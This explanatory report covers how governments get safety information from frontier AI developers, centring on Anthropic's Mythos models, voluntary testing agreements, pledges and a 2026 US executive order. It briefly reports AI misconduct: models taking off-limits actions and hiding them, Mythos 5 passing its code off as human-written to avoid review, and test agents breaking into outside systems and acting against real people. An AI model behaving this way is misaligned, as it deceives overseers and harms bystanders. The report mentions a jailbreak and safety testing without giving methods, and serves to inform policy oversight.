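# How governments get safety information from AI developers, and where voluntary cooperation stops

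## What governments need to know about AI models, and why they depend on developers

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are the first to learn what those systems can do, how well their safeguards work and what has gone wrong. Governments need much of this information to protect banks, power grids, hospitals and the public from the dangers these systems pose. Companies volunteer some of it, officials negotiate for it, legislatures require it, and occasionally an official learns it by accident.

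A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that roughly matches or exceeds the most advanced existing models in capability, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. The Center for American Progress wrote in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that three US companies had a clear lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and whoever has the weights can run the model. These three companies keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back.

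Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop people from doing harm with a model. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Governments care most about evaluations for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon.

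### The announcement of Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, usually called Mythos, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its staff had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

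*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, by having each turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for this; the skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning. Governments therefore cannot rely on finding the next such model by looking for one built for hacking.

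Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said at a conference on April 13 that his company, by contrast, had expected these abilities in the next really big model because of its work with earlier ones, according to *World needs to 'get ready' for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (Washington Technology, 2026).

Anthropic also decided by itself who would get Mythos. It kept the model off general sale and gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Even Anthropic's own safety policy did not require this restriction, according to a footnote in the Mythos *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that the company publishes with a model.

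Several public bodies had reason to want to know about such a model:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models for the US Commerce Department.
- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, with enforcement powers from August 2026.
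- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, sits within the Defense Department and has its own cybersecurity directorate.
- The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House and led the administration's response to Mythos.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, restricts foreign access to sensitive technology, and in June 2026 it turned that power on two of Anthropic's models.
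- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps US civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to defend their networks.

Governments learned of Mythos late and unevenly. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The public first heard of the model on March 26, when Fortune (2026) reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store. By March 29 the company was privately warning senior US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic and other technology companies about AI security on a call, according to a CNBC report cited in *Vance, Bessent questioned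 tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026). Anthropic later said that briefing the government had been a "priority from the start", a phrase that doesn't specify when the briefings began.

Governments mostly got briefings. Access to the model, which would have let them check what they were told, came more slowly. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA had been briefed but still had no access to Mythos, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026), although the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it. The NSA had access even though the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and it is unclear whether turmoil at the agency slowed its efforts to get access. By July, CISA was scanning government code with Mythos, according to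 Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

UK AISI published its own tests within six days of the announcement, Tech Policy Press noted. According to The Decoder, Politico contacted eight national cyber agencies in Europe and only Germany's confirmed talks with Anthropic, but the German agency had not been able to test the model.

Before the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). It reportedly objected because of a shortage of computing power. Anthropic said in a statement that appeared in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing additional users with the government.

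Mythos is a different model from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 explains that they share one set of weights. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos, went only to vetted partners, with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went on general release with extra safeguards, including filters that detect requests about topics such as hacking and pass them to a weaker model. The public product therefore differs only in its safeguards from the one Anthropic reserves for vetted defenders.

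### The information an authority needs

Governments first need test results for dangerous capabilities, because these determine how much the other information matters. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show what a public body can learn once it has access to a model. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any exercises at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos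 would get into a well-defended system. Performance was still rising at the largest computing budget the testers allowed, so the scores are something of a lower bound.

People without access to Mythos had to judge it from partial evidence. Epoch AI, a research institute, gathered about fifteen public cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos was a major advance in writing exploits. The security company AISLE found that freely available models could detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had advertised. But as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, AISLE's researchers had first isolated the code containing those flaws. Finding the right few lines among millions is the harder part. Anthropic could not settle the matter by publishing all its findings, because over 99% of the flaws still had no fix. Carlini and colleagues conceded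 that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and published digital fingerprints of their findings so that readers could later check that the documents had existed at the time.

Governments still partly depend on developers after a model is released, because outside testers then get the model with its safeguards on. Anthropic tests dangerous capabilities partly on a version without safeguards, which only the company can supply. It can also stop supplying new models. Techzine, citing an insider, reported that UK AISI did not receive the later Mythos 5.1.

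The strength of safeguards is the easiest of these matters to test from outside, since anyone can attack a model on general release, but by then the model is already in use. Anthropic had UK AISI and others try to break Fable 5's safeguards before release, and judged that getting past the cybersecurity ones was extremely difficult, though not impossible. On June 11, two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy told White House officials about a jailbreak his team had found. According to Fortune (2026), he was on a call with them about something else, and they referred him to Bessent. A single jailbreak does not refute Anthropic's judgement. To assess its significance, an official would need to know how much an attacker could do with it and how many people had tried it, and the company's monitoring records are the obvious source for this. There was also no common scale for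 the danger. Anthropic and its partners began to develop a framework for describing jailbreak risk consistently to government and industry only after this episode.

The security of model weights matters because a thief who copies them can run the model where the developer can't monitor it and train the safeguards away. Outsiders cannot inspect a company's internal network or see which employees can access the files, and a successful theft might leave no sign visible from outside. Anthropic lists "security controls to reduce risk of model weight theft" among its protections for Mythos. A government can learn from this that controls exist, but not whether they would stop a foreign intelligence service. Companies have a fair reason not to publish more, since the details would help thieves. The blog post exposed in March was a much milder lapse and is little evidence of how Anthropic guards its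 weights, but it does suggest that assurances about security are worth checking.

A company's internal use of unreleased models is perhaps the hardest thing for outsiders to see, because there is no product to buy and may be no sign that the model exists. Anthropic used Mythos internally for six weeks before announcing it. The company was worried enough about damage to its own systems that it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely, which it had never done before. It later disclosed that its models had on rare occasions taken actions that were clearly off limits, and even more rarely had seemed to hide them. In one example, Mythos 5 tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. All of this comes from the company's own account, published afterward. A legal duty that began on the day of release would not cover any internal use before then.

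The developer also tends to hold the best evidence about an incident. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents to attack about 30 targets, with the AI handling 80–90% of the tactical work. Each victim could see at most its own intrusion, but Anthropic could connect the intrusions and estimate the AI's share because the attackers had used its model. Other incidents begin in a developer's own tests. When Anthropic released the 5.1 versions of its models, it said it was less certain of its risk assessment because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

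Finally, an authority needs to know a developer's release plans to judge how long defenders have to prepare. Clark expected other companies to have systems like Mythos within months, and Chinese developers to publish open-weight ones a year to a year and a half later. Outsiders can make such forecasts from the general trend, but the release date, first customers and safeguards are business decisions that a company can change until the last day. Advance notice gives a government the chance to object. For example, OpenAI showed US officials its plans for GPT-5.6 before the launch on June 26 and, at their request, began with a small group of partners.

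Even a developer that shared all of this would give governments an incomplete picture. Anthropic acknowledged that it had found oversights late in its testing of Mythos that risked making it underestimate the model. It also said that its conclusions relied increasingly on subjective judgement because many of its tests had become too easy for the model. This seems a good reason for governments to want access for their own testers as well as reports. So far, both have depended largely on developers' goodwill. "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff," Clark said in April, according to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), but a company can change its position.

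### The accountability gap

The accountability gap arises when one group knows of a danger and decides what to do about it, but another must answer to the public for the result. This can happen on the company's side or the government's.

The people at the company who make these decisions answer to no authority. By choosing who got Mythos, Anthropic chose which organisations could find their own weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. Organisations it left out had nowhere to appeal. Some security experts and open-source developers thought every defender should have had the model, and some analysts suspected a marketing exercise. Anthropic may well have chosen correctly, and it proposed that an independent body might eventually take over the work. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that, whatever the right decision was, the public was relying on "a handful of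 private actors who aren't accountable to the public".

A government authority can obtain safety information and the power to act on it without answering to the public. The June 2026 order set up a voluntary government review of frontier models, and in early August the Trump administration reportedly completed the framework for it but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argued that under secret rules an administration could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other. The think tank offered no evidence that anything like this had happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did. The order also doesn't make clear who has the final say when government testers and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe to release, a question the Brennan Center raised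 in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

When a company shares information with a government, it can narrow the gap between what the two know but widen the gap between the government and the public. Publishing everything would not solve this, because a list of unpatched flaws would help attackers. When secrecy is necessary, the usual remedy is for legislators to question officials in private. In the case of Mythos, however, the House Homeland Security Committee's briefing in mid-May, more than five weeks after the announcement, was with Anthropic's executives, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

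## Agreeing on voluntary access and testing

A government that has no legal power to inspect an AI model can still ask the developer for access. Since 2023, American and British officials have collected public pledges from groups of companies and negotiated agreements with individual developers that let government staff test their models. Governments have learned more from the testing agreements, although the pledges got more attention.

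### From pledges to testing agreements

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies promised to share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to attack their own models to find failures (known as red-teaming), to have outsiders do the same, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on what their models could do.

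The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force, but nobody was responsible for checking that they did. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but took no action on the commitments.

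At an international summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments and leading developers backed the idea of testing new models before release, and Britain set up the institute that is now UK AISI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes the meeting as the start of consensus-building. A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more definite promises. Twenty companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, publish safety frameworks and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest promise, which was that in extreme cases a signatory would agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". However, each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. The promises also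 drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, so these three were largely agreeing to continue their existing practices.

US officials first gained access to models for testing in August 2024, when CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. These were memoranda of understanding, which set out what the parties intend to do and are not usually enforceable in court. In Britain, UK AISI has worked with developers on similar terms and has a memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2025 on voluntary work with the two institutes to test and strengthen safeguards.

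On May 5, 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities. That brought the number of developers with agreements to five, including all three American leaders. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency. CAISI has since taken a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).)

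On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the latest set of pledges, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Several developers had by then disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: internal controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord creates no legal duties, and it does little to inform the government because the auditor's findings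 go to the company's own board.

### How a government test works

How much testers can learn depends first on which version of the model they get. A tester using the public product sees the model and its safeguards together. If it refuses to write an attack program, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the safeguards blocked it. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Such a version shows roughly what the model could do for someone who had stolen the weights or found a very good jailbreak. To learn how hard it is to find such a jailbreak, testers need the safeguards switched on, and it helps if the developer explains how they work. The British government says developers have given it "deep system access" for this kind of work.

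The developer largely controls how long testing before release can take, because it decides when to hand over the model and when to release it, and CAISI's announcement mentions no minimum period. The agreements also cover testing after release, so CAISI can finish work it had no time for earlier, but a bad result at that stage comes too late to prevent early misuse.

Evaluators from other parts of the US government can take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, because evaluators may need secret knowledge to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon, for example, is correct. Classified testing also makes outsiders less likely to see the results. The public depends on what CAISI chooses to publish, and it stopped publishing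 its reports in 2026.

After testing, the company decides how to respond. NIST accurately describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", since a developer that gets a worrying result can fix the problem, postpone the release or go ahead anyway. UK AISI is in an even weaker position because it has no legal power to compel companies to share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

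UK AISI's test of Mythos in April 2026 shows what the work itself involves. Its hacking exercises are "capture the flag" tasks. Each hides a piece of text in a vulnerable computer system, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and retrieves the text, so scoring takes no judgement. The AI Security Institute averaged five runs for each model on the harder tasks, and let the model use up to 50 million tokens in a run. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and limiting them limits the computing power it can spend.)

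Such tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to carry out many steps in sequence, so the institute also built "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must get through. Mythos completed the 32-step corporate network in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is probably a better basis for comparing models, because it uses more information from each run.

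Mythos failed on another range, called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A month later the institute tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version completed the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on the corporate network could be luck, but the success on Cooling Tower is less likely to be. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so officials who had tested only the first would have had an outdated picture of the model's abilities.

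This is a general problem with testing once before release. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. It was unclear whether their results marked a new trend or a single jump.

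Government testing can itself cause harm, and an agreement with a developer is of limited use if the government has nowhere safe to run the model. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests live and review how it designs them. It was able to resume most testing by October 1, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

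### How well companies have kept their promises

Access can change quickly, as UK AISI found in September 2026. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but around the same time Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Later that month, the institute also lost early access to new models from both companies after the White House asked to have its own agencies test first, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. It regained access after 17 days. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT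 reports*. Brundage added that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, so the world may have lost the better of the two tests.

The Seoul pledges are easier to check because the signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks. By late 2025, eight of the twenty had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the other twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which drew on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though they acknowledged that this may be natural in such a young field. The more serious finding for a government is that the wording is often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

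Safety reports on individual models have also come late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google regarded the March version as experimental, and a promise to report at release is weak if the company can decide what counts as a release.

The most detailed study of compliance is by Wang and colleagues, who turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company shares non-public safety information with the government. They looked for evidence in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%.

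Scores on the commitments that matter most to governments were among the lowest. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, both for their 2024 testing agreements. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits its other numbers. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would want to tell customers anyway.

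These scores measure what companies disclose more than what they do. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, even though the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. A firm with excellent security that it chose not to discuss would score zero. Some of the companies that did badly on weight security hardly develop models of their own. Other scores are too high, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct seemed to contradict them. The two scorers initially agreed on about three-quarters of their decisions, and they blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments.

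A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better from the start. Settling this would require knowing what each company did before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that each company publish a report, six months after making a commitment, on what it has changed.

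They also recommend precise commitments and public verification. The 2026 accord has moved some way toward precise commitments. In early December its six signatories agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and as of November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News.

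### Why companies cooperate, and when they stop

People at leading AI companies gave two reasons for working with the White House in the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). They wanted to get defensive tools to cyber defenders sooner, and they saw a need to cooperate "to avoid more draconian steps". The second reason depends on a believable threat of regulation. Public opinion helps make the threat believable. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But Trump said when the accord was signed that AI firms should police themselves, and a company that expects this position to last has less to fear from refusing to cooperate.

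Companies also benefit from the tests. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release evaluations, and it is better for a developer to learn of these from a friendly government than from an attacker. The tests can also help developers commercially, because a government's finding that a model is alarmingly good at hacking advertises the model's abilities as well as warning the public. Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes the point that developers "have economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities".

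The main cost is delay. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to a securities filing. As an illustration, if a new model would add 10% to this, each day of delay would cost the company about $18.5 million in sales, and a 30-day delay would cost about $550 million.

The true cost could be quite different. Some customers would buy a month later, which makes the loss smaller, and the lost profit is less than the lost revenue because running the model costs money. But if a rival releases first and customers sign long contracts with it, the loss could be larger. A test causes no delay if it fits into the weeks when the company is still doing its own checks, so the loss depends on how much later the company releases the model rather than on how long the test takes.

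Companies seem to care about the length of reviews. The June 2026 order asks for up to 30 days of voluntary early access, down from 90 in an earlier version. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the change reportedly followed lobbying. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) says Politico called it a victory for the industry. If the whole period were a delay, removing 60 days would be worth about $1.1 billion in the example above.

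Government testing looks very cheap compared with these sums. One day's delay in the example costs more than CAISI's annual budget of $10 million, which is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI has also lacked a permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. If more staff could shorten tests by a few days, companies would gain far more than taxpayers spent. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the agency more money and support.

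Cooperation is likely to stop when it becomes more burdensome for developers or the threat of regulation fades. It can also stop for reasons that have little to do with the tests. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so it may see British testing of American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If McBride is right, UK AISI could lose access even if its work is excellent and it stays on good terms with every developer.

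### Whether silence gives a company away

According to a well-known argument in economics, companies will disclose what they know even if no law requires it. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

Suppose that AI models have safety ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each company knows its own model's rating and can prove it for free. If every company kept quiet, buyers would assume an average rating of 50, so every company above 50 would gain by publishing its rating. Buyers would then know that the silent companies are all below 50 and assume an average of 25, so the companies between 25 and 50 would gain by publishing too. This continues until only the company with the worst rating has no reason to publish, and buyers take silence to mean a very low rating. If this argument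 holds, a government only needs to ask companies for safety information and can treat a refusal as a sign of poor safety.

The argument is a good one, but it rests on several assumptions that often fail for AI.

One assumption is that outsiders know the company has a result to disclose. Suppose they think there is an even chance that it never ran the test. A company with a poor result can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no result. With the same spread of ratings, a company does better to stay silent whenever its rating is below about 41. (Outsiders value a silent company's model at the average across companies without a result, whose models are worth 50 on average, and companies that scored below 41, whose models are worth about 21 on average. There are more companies without a result, so the overall average is about 41.) The problem is worse for models that a company uses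 only internally, since outsiders may not know they exist.

Disclosure also has to do little harm to the company. If a company loses the equivalent of 20 points by disclosing, every company with a rating below 40 will stay silent. Buyers will assume that silent companies average 20, and a company rated 40 would be left with only 20 after disclosing. Disclosure can do real harm to AI developers, because some details of their security and of unpatched flaws are dangerous to publish. Showing the evidence privately to a government avoids much of this harm, which is one of the better arguments for testing agreements.

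A developer usually designs, runs and reports its own safety tests, so a reassuring result might only mean that the test was easy. A government test is more convincing, but it can reassure the public only if the agency publishes the result.

The argument also assumes that everyone agrees on which results are good news. A high score for hacking ability worries a government but attracts some customers, so a company might publicize it or conceal it, depending on whose reaction matters more. The argument also assumes that someone will penalize a company for staying silent, but the people who would suffer most from a cyberattack or a biological weapon are mostly not the developer's customers, so they can't penalize it by buying less.

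The findings of Wang and colleagues fit this fairly well. Every company disclosed its models' capabilities, which customers pay for. Only Anthropic gave public evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. If silence counted as an admission, the other 15 companies would have had a strong reason to say something about insider threats.

Governments are better placed than customers to treat a company's refusal as a bad sign about safety, because they can ask direct questions and threaten to legislate. But this works only if the refusal is the company's own choice. When UK AISI lost early access to models for 17 days at the US government's request, British officials could learn nothing from it about how safe the models were.

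### The case for voluntary methods

The best argument for voluntary agreements is that officials can change them quickly. In May 2026, people involved in the White House's talks with developers expected an agreement within weeks, and CAISI's agreements leave room to respond to new advances. Tests also go out of date quickly. After the first Mythos test, UK AISI concluded that simulated networks without defenders would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models, and it planned to add active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. A law that specified the old tests would have needed amending. But a law could let an agency choose the tests, so this argument counts more against detailed legislation than against legal powers of access.

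Governments also need developers' expertise. The people who trained a model have the best idea of where it might fail, and it is difficult to force them to share what they know. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI says it wants to work out good practice with developers, which could later become formal standards, and is not seeking to impose requirements on them. This seems sensible where nobody yet knows what good practice is. It is less convincing for matters that are already clear, such as whether a government should hear about a dangerous capability before release.

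Candour is harder to assess because it happens in private. Engineers may speak more freely about a weak safeguard if the admission can't lead to a fine. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that voluntary measures let companies aim at something other than reducing their legal risk. Developers give CAISI models without safeguards, which is some evidence of trust. But a company could be candid about most things and still leave out the one that would delay a release. Officials who rely on its goodwill also have a reason not to press too hard. A law can also protect candour, for example by barring regulators from using volunteered information to punish the company that provided it.

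Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether voluntary or compulsory methods work better, because most of both are new. Voluntary agreements can't reach a developer that refuses to sign, but they can help a government prepare for what that developer will release. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI can test a model without permission once its weights are public, but by then anyone else can use it too. If the gap between open-weight and closed models stays about the same, early tests of the leading American models give officials several months' warning of capabilities that will later be available to everyone.

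## Running a review before release: the United States process since June 2026

From August 2024, American officials tested new models under separate agreements between one small agency and individual companies. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which brought in several departments and laid out a common process. Officials would decide which models were capable enough to raise concern, examine them before anyone outside the company had access, and help choose the first customers. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't impose duties on companies unless an act of Congress allows it, so the review depends on developers agreeing to take part.

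### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers the review in one page. It gave the Departments of the Treasury, Defense (acting through the Director of the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) until August 1 to build the process. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, among others. The order does not mention CAISI, which was already testing models.

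Section 3(a) calls for a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that lets officials compare models. It measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials. That phrase could refer to setting the threshold, judging each model, or both, but commentators have generally assumed that the Director judges individual models.

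Officials share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that a company can decline the program but not the label, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The label creates no duties under the order, but officials with other powers may take notice of it.

Under the voluntary framework described in Section 3(b), developers can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. They can also give the government access to a covered model, under rules on matters such as confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get the model early.

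The access lasts "up to 30 days", so a developer could offer the government a shorter period, such as a weekend, and still comply with the text. The period comes before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", but much of the reporting describes it as coming before public release. Fortune (2026) described vetting for up to a month before public release, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that companies had up to 30 days to submit models before their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the order's wording.

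The difference would have mattered for Mythos, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April and kept off general sale. A review timed to end before public release might never have begun, but under the order's wording it would have come before the partners got the model. When a model goes to partners first and the public later, the government gets access before the public by 30 days plus the length of the partner stage. If a developer plans no partner stage, the order specifies no date to count back from, though presumably the public release date would be used.

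The order doesn't set criteria for choosing trusted partners, but it gives two purposes, "secure innovation" and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. A separate clause directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organizations are very different from the technology companies and the large bank that Anthropic named as its partners for Mythos.

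Section 3(c) of the order bars anyone from reading section 3 as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but this does not amount to a promise that the government will never block a model, because section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against two Anthropic models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licence requirement even without section 3(c), because the order invokes no statute that would support one.

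Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government. If a review ran past 30 days, or officials rejected a developer's chosen partner, the developer would need some other legal ground to sue.

### How 90 days became 30

The administration first considered stronger measures. In early May, it was discussing a plan to require the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state and local governments used them, Axios reported (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). Some officials compared the oversight they envisioned to that of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the testing. Nextgov/FCW found signs that the administration preferred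 the spy agencies (*Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*, 2026), and the NSA's power to designate models is consistent with that preference.

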